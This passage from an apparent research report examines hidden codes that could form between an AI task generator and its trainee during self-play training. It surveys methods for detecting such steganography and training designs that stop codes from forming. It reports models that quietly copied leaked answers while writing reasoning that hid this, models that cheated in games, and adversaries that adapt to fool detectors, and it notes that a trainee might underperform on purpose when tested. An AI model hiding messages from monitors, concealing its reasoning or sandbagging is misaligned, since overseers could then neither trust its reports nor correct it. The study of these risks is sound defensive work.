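An outsider could use a leaked answer in plain English just as well as the trainee could, so it is not a private code. But the reward would also favour an arbitrary phrase that happened to change this trainee's answers a lot. An outsider wouldn't react to the phrase the same way, and training would have taught the generator to write it for its effect. The trainee's own training may work against this, since it teaches the trainee to manage without the hint.

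### Has anyone measured leaked answers?

Several systems include measures to stop generators from leaking answers, so their developers evidently expect it to happen. Wei and colleagues tell their generator not to leave comments that reveal the bug or contain the correct code. They also delete the software's version history before the trainee starts work, because it contains the original code. Kuba and colleagues tell their generator not to include hints or "leak information". These instructions may reduce open hints, but they don't show how often the model obeys them. None of the seven automatic checks that Wei and colleagues apply to a new bug looks for hints.

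*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with an automatic check. A leak would be especially easy in this system because the generator starts from the answer. It receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches for documents about it, and writes a question that the name answers. The program discards any question that contains the answer. A copy of the model then tries to answer each remaining question using the generator's documents. If it succeeds, the question goes to the trainee, which has to do its own search. The generator gets a higher reward when the trainee fails.

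The text check catches only an answer written out in full, so a clue in the wording would pass. However, the generator has no reason to give the trainee a clue, because it gains when the copy with the documents succeeds and the trainee doesn't. This resembles PAIRED's preference for the antagonist. Lu and colleagues describe how a generator could exploit this. After reading five biographies, it could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which is easy for a reader with the same five biographies but hopeless for anyone searching the whole collection.

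The question works because the generator shares information with one reader and not the other. Anyone with the five biographies could answer it too, so it isn't a private code. Lu and colleagues made such questions less likely to pass by mixing unrelated documents in with the generator's. With four extra documents, the trained model averaged 60.0% on simpler questions and 41.6% on multi-step questions, compared with 58.5% and 38.2% with none. With seven, the scores fell to 57.8% and 35.9%, apparently because the extra documents confused the copy doing the checking.

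None of the papers in this section directly measures how often a generator gives its trainee the answer, whether openly or in a hidden code. Huang and colleagues come closest, but they infer leakage from test scores and don't count the hints that contain a solution. A hidden code could not explain the gains that two of the papers report on outside tests, though it could still explain some of the reward during training. Wei and colleagues' model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two collections of real software problems with descriptions written by people. With the Guide, Bailey and colleagues' small model ended up proving more theorems than a related model almost a hundred times its size could prove with four attempts at each.

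## How could anyone tell that a code is in use?

A trainee that does well in its own generator's levels and badly elsewhere may have learned a code. It may instead have practised on too narrow a range of levels, or the outside levels may be harder. An auditor can look for more direct evidence in the levels, in the trainee's behaviour, or in how the trainee differs from an outsider.

### Does an incidental feature predict the answer?

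The cheapest test needs only a collection of levels and their answers. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the prize door $D$ and the wall colour $C$,

$$I(D;C) = H(D) - H(D \mid C)$$

where $H(D)$ is the entropy of the door and $H(D \mid C)$ is the average entropy that remains once the colour is known. Ten equally likely doors have an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. With a ten-colour code, the colour leaves no uncertainty, so the mutual information is the full 3.32 bits. With five colours, each standing for a pair of doors, one bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2.32 bits. With random paint it is 0.

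Estimates from a limited sample come out too high, because some colours appear with some doors more often by chance. In 1,000 levels with random paint, the estimate averages about 0.06 bits. To allow for this, the auditor can shuffle the colours among the levels many times and recalculate the estimate each time. If the original estimate is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

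A weak code can take thousands of levels to detect. Suppose the generator follows its ten-colour code so rarely that a trainee who knows the code succeeds 12% of the time instead of 10%. The mutual information is then about 0.003 bits, and the auditor would need more than 8,000 levels for an 80% chance of detecting the code.

The auditor also has to know which features to test. Testing 50 unrelated features at the 5% level produces two or three false alarms on average, so each feature needs a stricter threshold. A code may also combine features. Suppose the wall colours and floor colours are both numbered from 0 to 9, and the last digit of their sum gives the door. Each colour alone then has no mutual information with the door, but the two together have 3.32 bits. With twenty features, the auditor would have to test 190 pairs to find such a code, and many more combinations if it used three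 or four features.

A more general method is to train a neural network to predict the answer from the incidental features alone, then test it on new levels. In the ten-door level, accuracy reliably above 10% would mean that the features leak the answer. The network should find most simple codes, because it learns from the right answers, while the trainee learns only from rewards. It might miss a complicated code that the trainee learned in small steps as the code developed.

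None of this shows that the trainee uses the feature, or that the generator learned to provide it.

### What do the environments reveal without the answers?

An auditor without the answers can only ask whether the levels look like those of an innocent generator. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, worked out how well any such test can do. Let $P_C$ be the probability distribution of innocent objects and $P_S$ the distribution of objects that carry hidden messages. Their relative entropy measures how far apart they are:

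$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

It is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. A hiding scheme is "ε-secure" if its relative entropy is at most $\varepsilon$.

An auditor can make two kinds of mistake, accusing an innocent sender (with probability $\alpha$) or missing a hidden message (with probability $\beta$). Whatever test the auditor uses, the two probabilities must satisfy

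$$\alpha \log_2 \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha) \log_2 \frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \le \varepsilon$$

The more alike the two distributions are, the more false accusations the auditor must accept to miss fewer messages. An auditor who never accuses an innocent sender misses at least a fraction $2^{-\varepsilon}$ of the hidden messages. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, the auditor accuses guilty and innocent senders equally often, so the test does no better than guessing.

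The ten-colour code falls into this last case, because it uses each colour as often as random paint does.

A code that changes the frequencies gets easier to detect as levels accumulate. Suppose an innocent generator paints half of its corridors red and a signalling one paints 60% of them red. The relative entropy between the two colour distributions is about 0.03 bits per level. An auditor who must never make a false accusation would miss at least 98% of such signalling generators after one level. After 100 independent levels, that minimum falls to 13%.

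The result depends on knowing what innocent objects look like. Cachin illustrates this with the one-time pad, a cipher that turns a message into what looks like random bits. If the prisoners' innocent letters were also random bits, the cipher would be perfectly secure by this definition, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange such letters. A learned generator may have no innocent version to compare with, because its levels change throughout training. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, raise the same objection to applying the classical approach to language models' written reasoning.

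The generator could hide the code from an auditor who has the answers by adding a secret number to the door number before choosing the colour, with a new secret for every level. The trainee would need the same secrets. The two agents have no obvious source of shared secrets, but they could calculate one from some other feature of each level, as in the example with the wall and floor colours.

### Changing the feature and watching the trainee

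An auditor who can edit levels and run the trainee in them can test for a code more directly by repainting the corridor, leaving the prize where it is, and checking whether the trainee still finds it.

The number of levels needed depends on how much the trainee relies on the paint. Suppose its success rate is $p_1$ in the original levels and $p_2$ in the repainted ones, with $\bar{p}$ halfway between. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, each group needs about

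$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

levels. If repainting cuts success from 0.5 to 0.1, as it would with a five-colour code, $n$ is about 20. For a two-colour code, which raises success only to 0.2, it is about 200. If the code raises success from 0.10 to 0.12, it is about 3,800. That is nearly 7,700 attempts in total, which is cheap for a corridor but not for a software task that takes an hour.

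Painting everything grey might confuse a trainee that has never seen a grey corridor, and its success could fall for that reason alone. Swapping the paint between levels avoids this problem because every colour is still familiar.

An auditor who has worked out the code can also paint the corridor the colour that signals a wrong door. A trainee that follows a ten-colour code will go to that door every time. Its success rate drops to 0%, below the 10% it would get by guessing, and the auditor can predict each mistake.

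Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used a test of this kind on language models. They put the correct answer before each maths problem, as if it were the problem's number, and trained models by reinforcement learning to solve the problems. To see which successes depended on the leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. They consider this stricter than removing the answer. The models had learned to copy the number without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In one example, a model calculated that a horse would earn 2 carrots, then found a reason to answer 0, the number at the start of the problem.

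The researchers had planted that number, so it was a cue. But the experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model to use an answer disguised as an irrelevant detail, and that changing the detail reveals that the model is using it.

Changing one feature at a time can miss a code that the generator repeats in the paint, the floor and the lighting. The auditor should therefore redraw every incidental feature at once. If the agent's success rate falls, redrawing half of the features at a time can narrow down which ones carry the code. With 32 features and a code in only one of them, this takes five rounds.

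Text is harder to redraw, because the auditor has to remove a possible code without changing the task. One option is to have another language model rewrite it. Anwar and colleagues tested this with a model trained to summarize loan applications while secretly indicating the applicant's nationality, which determined the right decision in their data. They planted six codes, one at a time. One of them used "employment" for one nationality and "job" for the other.

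A mild rewrite left five of the codes largely intact, and the model that knew the code still made the right decision 84% to 100% of the time. A stronger rewrite disrupted all four codes based on formatting or wording, but it damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries, in one case turning 12 years into "a decade and a half". Neither rewrite did much to the two codes that worked through meaning, such as presenting the same facts favourably or unfavourably. Therefore, if a trainee does worse on rewritten tasks, the rewriting may have damaged the tasks, and if it does equally well, a code may have survived.

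### How early does the trainee know the answer?

An auditor who has no idea which feature to change can look at how much work the trainee does. A trainee that reads the door from the paint knows the answer before it starts reasoning. Wang and colleagues developed a measure of this called TRACE:

1. Cut off the model's written reasoning at several points.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately, and record its average reward.
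3. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning completed, and measure the area under the curve.

A model that needs its reasoning earns little reward until near the end, so the area is small, while a model that already has the answer earns the reward almost from the start, which makes the area larger. An area is suspicious if it exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

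In one test on maths problems, TRACE scored close to 1 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. A much larger language model that read the complete reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored less than 0.1.

In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a short calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. The models took longer to learn to exploit it but eventually earned almost as much reward. The reading model detected the exploit more often, because the trainee had to write out the calculation. A complicated code might be easier to detect too, if the trainee has to write out the steps to decode it.

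TRACE can also help locate an unknown leak. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores, and another language model compared the groups and identified the leak as the number in front of the problem. They had already told the model in its prompt that cheating cases typically had hints at the beginning, so its task was easier than finding a code that nobody suspected.

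The method doesn't work for tasks that need little reasoning, or for trainees that don't write out their reasoning. It could also miss a code that gives only a small part of the answer, since the trainee would still have to work out the rest. False alarms are possible if training makes the trainee reason for longer than it needs to, because the trainee will then often know the answer early.

### Does an outsider react in the same way?

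Changing a feature of the environment shows whether the trainee depends on it, but an outside agent might react the same way, for example if three lamps mark door three.

Denamganaï proposed a measure that compares the two agents, called Partner-Outsider Positive Listening, or PoPLi. It rewrites a message so that the wording changes but the meaning stays the same, then measures how much each agent's behaviour changes. The distance between two distributions of actions, $p$ and $q$, is

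$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. If $z$ is the original message, $\Pi(z)$ the rewritten one and $\pi_L$ the policy of a listener $L$, the listener's sensitivity to wording is

$$\mathrm{PL}(L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_L(\cdot \mid z),\, \pi_L(\cdot \mid \Pi(z))\big)\right]$$

and PoPLi is $\mathrm{PL}(\text{partner}) - \mathrm{PL}(\text{outsider})$. An agent that behaves randomly will differ from one attempt to the next even when the message stays the same. Denamganaï therefore collected two sets of replies to the original message and subtracted the distance between them.

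The experiment used the price-signalling market described earlier, where the first letter of one seller's messages signalled to another whether to hold or lower its price. It ran ten simulated markets of each kind, and the test replayed 40 decisions from each kind. The outsider was a fresh copy of the same model. It saw the public history but not the second seller's private instructions or notes.

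| Type of market | PoPLi | Markets flagged by a model reading every seller's messages |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Two sellers share a reward | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, and one seller states its plans openly | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and a first-letter code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and a stated plan | 0.48 when they agree, 0.53 when they conflict | 9 of 10 |

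PoPLi was clearly above zero only where there was a code. The model that read the messages flagged nearly all the innocent markets, because other sellers talked openly about minimum prices. A version that read only the signalling seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets. It could not have distinguished the code markets from those with only a shared reward, because the seller's messages came from the same script in both.

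The experiment is an easy case because Denamganaï supplied the code and chose one that rewriting would destroy. If two agents had learned a code that depended on the messages' content, rewriting would preserve it and PoPLi would be about 0. For example, a seller might mention the weather to signal "hold your price", and a faithful rewrite would still mention the weather.

PoPLi could also miss a convention that the outsider, as a copy of the same model, shares. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider built on another company's model. If the gap is larger with that outsider, the shared weights probably carry part of the convention. Agents that expected the test could also defeat it by checking that a message was genuine before acting.

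The same approach could work for generated environments:

1. Choose some of the generator's levels at random.
2. Make a second version of each, with the same rules, layout and answer but new incidental features.
3. Let the trainee and an outsider attempt both versions several times.
4. Measure how much each agent's choices change, after subtracting ordinary variation.
5. Subtract the outsider's change from the trainee's.

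In the ten-door level, a trainee that knows a ten-colour code changes its choice in 90% of randomly repainted levels, and keeps the same door only when the new colour matches the old one. An outsider that ignores the paint doesn't change its choices beyond ordinary variation, so the gap between the two is 0.9. For levels too, the test misses a code carried by something that affects the task. If the generator set a maze whenever the answer was "left" and a sorting puzzle whenever it was "right", the second version of each level would have to keep the same type of task, and so would keep the code.

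The choice of outsider matters too. An outsider that had learned a different colour code from another generator would react to new paint just as strongly as the trainee. The gap between them would be 0, even though only the trainee was finding the prize.

### How much does the feature help each agent?

Comparing success avoids that problem. The steganographic gap, the measure that Anwar and colleagues propose, is based on how much a message improves each agent's performance. If $U$ is the best average score an agent can achieve on some chosen task, the value of the message $Z$ to that agent is

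$$I = U(\text{with } Z) - U(\text{without } Z)$$

and the steganographic gap is the difference between its value to the intended receiver and its value to an outsider:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{outsider}}$$

Dividing $\Delta$ by $I_{\text{receiver}}$ gives a normalised gap, the share of the message's value that only the receiver can use.

An auditor cannot remove the paint from a corridor but can replace it with random paint. In the ten-door level, a trainee that knows the code has a success rate of 0.1 with random paint and 1 with the original, a gain of 0.9. The outsider with the wrong code has a success rate of 0.1 with either paint, so it gains nothing. The gap between the two gains is 0.9, and the normalised gap is 1.

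The subtraction also accounts for the advantage a trainee gains from ordinary practice. Suppose the trainee succeeds in 80% of its generator's levels and an outsider in 50%. The trainee may do better only because it has practised on that generator's levels. If redrawing the incidental features lowers the trainee's success to 75% and leaves the outsider's at 50%, only 5 of the 30 percentage points depend on those features.

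Comparing four success rates takes more attempts than comparing two. Each group would need about 26 levels instead of 20 for the five-colour code, and about 7,400 for a code that raises success from 0.10 to 0.12.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on planted codes. In one experiment, models learned to track a coin using codewords, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The normalised gap reached 0.92 with an outsider that didn't know the codewords, and was about 0 with two copies of the same model. In the loan experiment, the gap was 27 to 52 percentage points for all six codes, including the two that worked through meaning. The measure can detect such codes because it doesn't rely on rewriting to remove them. The version for levels described above would lose this advantage, since it redraws only features that don't affect the task.

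In another experiment, a model learned to signal the right loan decision through the tone of its summary. The original, untrained model could use the tone equally well, so there was no positive gap, and the tone was an open hint by this report's definitions.

A gap can also appear because the outsider is less capable or unfamiliar with the style. One of the loan codes put headings in capitals for one nationality and in lower case for the other. The outsider got only 48% of its decisions right on these summaries, partly because they were longer and vaguer than the ones it had trained on. When it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, it got 65% right.

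The measure also depends on the chosen task. Suppose the trainee learns from a mark only that its own generator built the level. If the auditor measures how often the trainee finds the prize, the gap will be 0. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them.

They also prove that a message can look useless if the test leaves out something the receiver will have later. Suppose the colour represents the last digit of the sum of the current and previous levels' door numbers. A trainee that remembers the previous door number can work out the current one. An auditor who tests levels one at a time will find that both agents guess at random and that colour and door have no mutual information. Testing the levels in their original order, with the trainee's memory intact, would reveal the code. A trainee that recognised the test could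 still hide the code by doing badly on purpose.

### Did the generator adapt too?

A positive result on any of these tests could still come from a cue, such as a bug that matches the colours to the doors. The trainee would learn the match from practice and an outsider would not know it, so PoPLi and the steganographic gap would both be high.

To find out whether the generator had adapted to the trainee, an auditor could save both agents partway through training and then continue training them in two runs. In one run, a program would scramble the paint before the trainee saw it. If the trainee's response was sustaining the code, the match between colours and doors should gradually weaken in that run and persist in the other. If a bug was causing the match, it would be the same in both runs.

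A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a generator that no longer gained from the code might keep painting by it, especially if nothing in its reward favoured variety. Training logs could help, since a match that grew stronger only after the trainee began to respond to the paint would suggest a signal.

### What each test needs and what it can miss

| Test | Access needed | What it can miss |
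|---|---|---|
| Comparing levels with innocent ones | The levels and a reliable innocent sample | Any code that leaves the usual frequencies unchanged |
| Mutual information | The levels, the answers and a list of incidental features | Complicated combinations, and codes that span several levels |
| Redrawing features | Editable levels and a trainee to run in them | Codes in features that affect the task |
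| TRACE | The trainee's written reasoning, and a way to make it answer early | Small hints, and tasks that need little reasoning |
| PoPLi | Editable levels, the trainee and an outsider | Codes carried by meaning, and conventions that the outsider shares |
| Steganographic gap | The same, plus a suitable task and a way to score it | Information that doesn't affect the score, and deliberate underperformance |
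| Continuing training with scrambled paint | Saved copies of both agents and the training system | Codes that the generator keeps using out of habit |

Only the last test can separate a signal from a cue. It also takes the most resources, so it makes sense to run it only after one that takes fewer has found something.

### Testing the tests

A detector that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found a code that was there. To test this, researchers need cases where they already know whether a code is present. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built known cases for a related problem, detecting cheating. They added a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle and hid the solution in a file, or left an exploitable bug in the game's code. In two-player games, they planted files that let a player read or alter the opponent's instructions.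 A program recorded each use of these opportunities, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether the model had cheated.

On average across 12 models, 17% of runs included some form of cheating. The rate of cheating with the hidden solution ranged from 0% to 56% across models. Models generally cheated more when the game was harder. A trainee might likewise have more reason to use a code in levels it can't solve honestly.

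Unlike opening a file, looking at a wall leaves no record. To test for colour codes, researchers could instead plant a code of known strength in some training runs and use random paint in others, then give the trainees and levels to auditors who don't know which are which. Even if a detector caught all 20 planted codes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

Researchers can also plant only the codes they think of, and a code that develops in training may change in response to the detector, even if neither agent knows about the detector. If developers discard every level that fails a paint test, codes in the paint stop being rewarded, and training becomes more likely to favour a code in the position of a harmless block. Wang and colleagues expect a similar effect if developers penalise high TRACE scores, because the model could learn to cheat in ways that show up only after the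 full reasoning.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes testing detectors against an opponent that keeps changing its code. In each round, the opponent tries several variations and keeps the one that the detector rates least suspicious, provided it still carries enough information. The test produces a curve showing how detection declines over the rounds. Ghanem has designed the test but not yet reported measurements from it.

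The paper also gives a limit for any detector that sees only the agents' messages, actions and timing. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $\varepsilon$ is the relative entropy between innocent and colluding behaviour, now using natural logarithms, then

$$\text{detection rate} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

An opponent that keeps $\varepsilon$ below 0.005 therefore keeps the detection rate from one batch of evidence within 5 percentage points of the false-alarm rate. More evidence helps, but Ghanem warns that agents could spread a message over many sessions, so that a detector examining each session separately finds little.

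A code has to help the trainee in order to spread, which gives the auditor of a generator an advantage. The auditor can redraw the incidental features and measure how much they were helping by how far the trainee's success drops. If the code changes so that those features carry less information, the trainee also gains less from it. The code could avoid detection by this test and keep its value only if it used features that the auditor doesn't redraw, or if the trainee behaved differently when it was being tested.

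## How can training be arranged so that a code does not form or does not pay?

A developer who suspects a code may find it easier to change the training so that a code can't form or isn't worth learning than to find the code first. A code depends on a lasting pairing of the two agents, a feature to carry the message, an agreed meaning, and a reward for getting the message across, and developers can interfere with any of these. Nobody seems to have tried this on a code between a generator and its trainee, so the evidence comes from related problems.

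### Rotating the partners

If a code works only between the agents that learned it, one remedy is to keep changing which agents are paired. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a kind of rotation called context swapping in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They were concerned with learners that improve their results by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, could make its predictions more accurate by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

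In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays a repeated game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. The training algorithm counts only immediate reward, so the agent should never cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate did better over time, and cooperation spread.

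Context swapping moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. The point a learner would have earned by cooperating goes to the next learner to arrive, so cooperating no longer benefits the learner that does it. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one configuration with ten learners. Context swapping also worked in a second simple test, which involved predicting numbers.

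Swapping failed in a simulation of news recommendation. Twenty recommenders each served their own group of simulated readers, whose interests and loyalty changed with the articles they saw. Swapping recommenders between groups had no significant effect on how much the readers changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues point out that the groups started out identical but drifted apart, so the best recommendations for one group could be wrong for another. Trainees would drift apart in the same way, and a generator adapted to a trainee that gets lost in long corridors may be of little use to one that doesn't.

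Context swapping removes the benefit of acting now to gain from the same partner later. This would affect a generator that reassigns its colours to collect reward while the trainee relearns them, because another generator would collect that reward. A simple code doesn't depend on later gains, since each side benefits as soon as the other responds.

A simple code could spread through the whole group. Suppose 100 generators and 100 trainees play the two-door game, and everyone meets everyone between updates. Each generator then learns from the average trainee and each trainee from the average generator, so the group's average bias grows by 10% per update, as it did for a single pair. The average starts smaller than a typical individual bias because 100 accidental biases in different directions mostly cancel. If it is a tenth of the size, the group needs about 24 more updates than a single pair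 to reach the same bias. With noisy rewards the delay would be far longer, since a bias one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many attempts to detect. But once the code had formed, all the agents would share it, and swapping partners would no longer expose it. Developers would need separate groups that never mix during training, so they could test each trainee in another group's levels.

### Scrubbing the levels

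A program can remove a colour code directly by repainting every corridor at random before the trainee sees it. The trainee's success rate in the ten-door level then stays at 10% whatever the generator does. The repainting has to be thorough, because if the program repainted only 30% of the corridors, a trainee that knew a ten-colour code would still find the prize 73% of the time.

Cope and Schoots tested whether randomising a channel prevents fixed codes. In their game, two agents see three items one after another, and the sender sends one of five symbols with each. The sender then sees one of the items again, hidden from the receiver, and sends one more symbol, from which the receiver has to name the item. Normally trained agents scored perfectly when paired with themselves but averaged only 0.39 with agents they had not trained with, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Swapping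 the symbols around in transit, differently each episode, raised that average to 0.96. Replacing 30% of messages with random symbols raised it to 0.98, but this method also needed a training objective that rewarded agents for sticking to the code shown earlier in the episode.

Randomisation prevented the agents from relying on fixed codes, but they still communicated by using the first part of each episode to establish what each symbol meant. A trainee can't do this in the ten-door level, where the episode ends after one door. If an episode had twenty corridors and the program swapped the colours in the same way throughout, the trainee could find the prize behind door three in one red corridor and go straight to door three in the next. Choosing each corridor's colour separately at random would prevent this, because the colour the trainee sees would no longer depend on the generator's choice.

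For text and programs, scrubbing might mean renaming variables, standardising the layout and deleting comments. Absolute Zero performed worse without comments, which suggests that this kind of scrubbing can hurt performance more than repainting a wall does. Another option is to have a different model write the description from the finished task. ACES used this method to stop its puzzle writer from misleading the labeller.

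The main limit of randomising the generator's choices is that developers can't do it to choices that matter to the task. Suppose the generator also sets the length of the corridor, from one to ten metres, because longer walks are harder. It could use the length to indicate the door, and ten lengths would work as well as ten colours. Randomising the length would destroy this code, but it would also take away the generator's control over difficulty. The same applies to the walls of a maze, the bug in a program or the subject of a question. It can even be hard to tell which choices matter, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

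### Removing arbitrary meanings

Research on zero-shot coordination, in which agents trained separately have to cooperate at their first meeting, offers ways to discourage private conventions without closing the channel. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes one such convention, in which *Hanabi* players can learn in training that a hint about blue cards means "play your leftmost card". The convention raises the score with a familiar partner but is useless with a new one.

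*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its remedy with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both earn a reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only a ninth of the time. Strangers do better to choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out.

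Other-play trains agents to make this kind of choice. The developer first lists the problem's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling it that leave everything important unchanged. In each episode, the program then relabels the world differently for each agent. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings and $J$ the expected return of a pair, training looks for the two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, with the highest average return over all the relabellings:

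$$\max_{\pi_1,\, \pi_2} \; \frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J\big(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)\big)$$

Here $|\Phi|$ is the number of relabellings, and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the second agent's policy in the relabelled world. A convention that depends on arbitrary labels does badly on average, because the partner's labels keep changing. In Hanabi, agents trained with other-play scored higher with independently trained partners than agents trained with ordinary self-play did.

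In the ten-door level, random relabelling of the colours would make "red means door three" useless, but the generator could still signal through which surfaces share a colour. If it paints the walls, floor and ceiling separately, there are five possible patterns: all the same, all different, or any one different from the other two. Five patterns are enough to raise success to 50%. A fourth surface would raise the number of patterns to fifteen, enough for a different pattern for each of the ten doors.

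A similar shift happened in Hanabi. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents whose training scrambled the colours tended to use the cards' ranks instead, so that a hint about a card's rank came to mean that the card was safe to play. Other-play favours conventions that a stranger would also arrive at, so it would make a generator's code less private, but the generator could still give answers away, for example by using three lamps to mean door three.

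Hu, Lerer, Foerster and colleagues proposed a stricter method, off-belief learning, in 2021. An agent trained this way interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them by a fixed rule, such as picking at random. The agent can then learn from a move's real effects, but not from any meaning assigned to it by convention.

The Cat & Dog game shows the effect. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob can either guess which it is or give up for a reward of 0.5. The pair gains 10 for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, or remove a wall for a penalty of 5 so that Bob sees the animal. If Bob treats the light as random, a guess is worth 0 on average while the wall is up, so he gives up. Alice does better to remove the wall, which leaves the pair with 5. In ordinary self-play, they would agree on a meaning for the light and earn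 10.

In the ten-door level, the program could apply this by hiding the prize again after the generator has painted the corridor, and rewarding the trainee according to the new position. The paint would then carry no information about where the prize is. Unlike repainting, this could also deal with codes in features that matter, because the corridor would keep the length that the generator chose. But the program must be able to redraw the hidden part of a task without changing the visible part. That is possible with a prize, but usually not with a bug in software that the trainee can read, because moving the bug would change the visible text.

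Language models may already have signalling conventions before they train on a task. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, with no training on the Cat & Dog game, consistently used the light to mean "cat". It could therefore coordinate with itself but did badly with other models. In one failed game, GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning. Rotating trainees among copies of Gemini would do little to disrupt this convention, so a developer who rotates partners should use models of different origins.

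Hayler and colleagues also gave the agents a shared text of general principles for coordination, and the agents then consistently took the safe reward of 5 in Cat & Dog. A similar instruction might discourage a generator from using arbitrary signals, but this experiment involved no training, and training that rewards signalling could gradually override the instruction.

### Paying the generator for something else

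A generator has no direct incentive to use a code if its reward doesn't depend on the trainee's success. Wei and colleagues ran an experiment that rewarded the bug writer simply for valid bugs, and it suggests that dropping the solve rate from the reward can do very little harm. In the ten-door level, a generator with that kind of reward would have no reason to start painting corridors by a code. It might still tend to paint some doors' corridors red by accident, and the trainee could learn to exploit that as a cue.

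Zero-sum rewards also remove the incentive to signal. COvolve (Sygkounas) has the environment designer look for levels on which a mixture of past policies does badly, so a trick that defeats only the latest policy gets less reward. Minimax rewards like this one can favour impossible levels, so the maze experiments needed handwritten checks that each level was feasible.

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reward that estimates how useful a task is for a purpose outside the game. A program takes a verified solution to the generated task and calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the trainee's weights would move if it trained on that solution. It does the same for a set of reference problems. The generator's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

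$$r(\tilde{x}) = \frac{\langle g(\tilde{x}), g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g(\tilde{x}) \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

where $g(\tilde{x})$ is the gradient for the generated task $\tilde{x}$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the one for the reference problems. The reward is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It applies only to tasks that the trainee solves in some but not all of its attempts.

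The main experiment used the coding tasks from Absolute Zero, with 32 maths problems as the reference set. Compared with Absolute Zero's own reward for difficulty, the new reward raised average scores by 1.5 percentage points on coding tests and 2.7 on maths tests, but it took about a third more computing time for the same number of steps. With equal computing time, the advantage was about one point or less.

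In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the generator could see its reference theorem and learned to copy it. At the peak, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced this share to below 0.5%. Developers who use a reference set should probably keep it out of the generator's prompts, as the coding experiment did.

If the reference problems tested map reading, learning that red means door three would probably move the weights in an unrelated direction, so a colour code would bring the generator little reward. A vague code could still help levels pass the solve-rate filter. When the trainee makes eight random guesses at the same corridor, it gets a mixture of successes and failures in 57% of levels, compared with 99% when it has a five-colour code. If the levels had some real value for map reading, the generator would therefore be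 rewarded for more of them.

### Training them at different times

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, keep the two learners apart:

1. The generator receives a document and a target success rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, and writes a question.
2. A fixed solver attempts the question eight times. The generator earns more the closer the success rate is to the target, and loses reward if the question isn't based on the document.
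3. After this training, the developers freeze the generator and have it write a complete set of questions.
4. The trainee learns from these questions, from easy to hard. The answer key comes from a vote among attempts by a copy of the trainee that can read the document.

In the two-door game, a fixed solver stops the two sides' biases from strengthening each other. If the solver has a slight bias of $y = 0.02$, the generator's bias grows by only 0.002 per update. A generator rewarded for the solver's success would need 490 updates to develop a perfectly consistent habit, and the solver would still succeed only 51% of the time. Noise would probably swamp such a small incentive.

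But if the habit did form, the new trainee would learn to read it in about ten updates, because the generator would already be behaving consistently. The generator would more easily discover a clue that the fixed solver understands from the start, such as three lamps for door three. A fixed solver from another model family would be less likely to share the generator's associations, though it might still share some.

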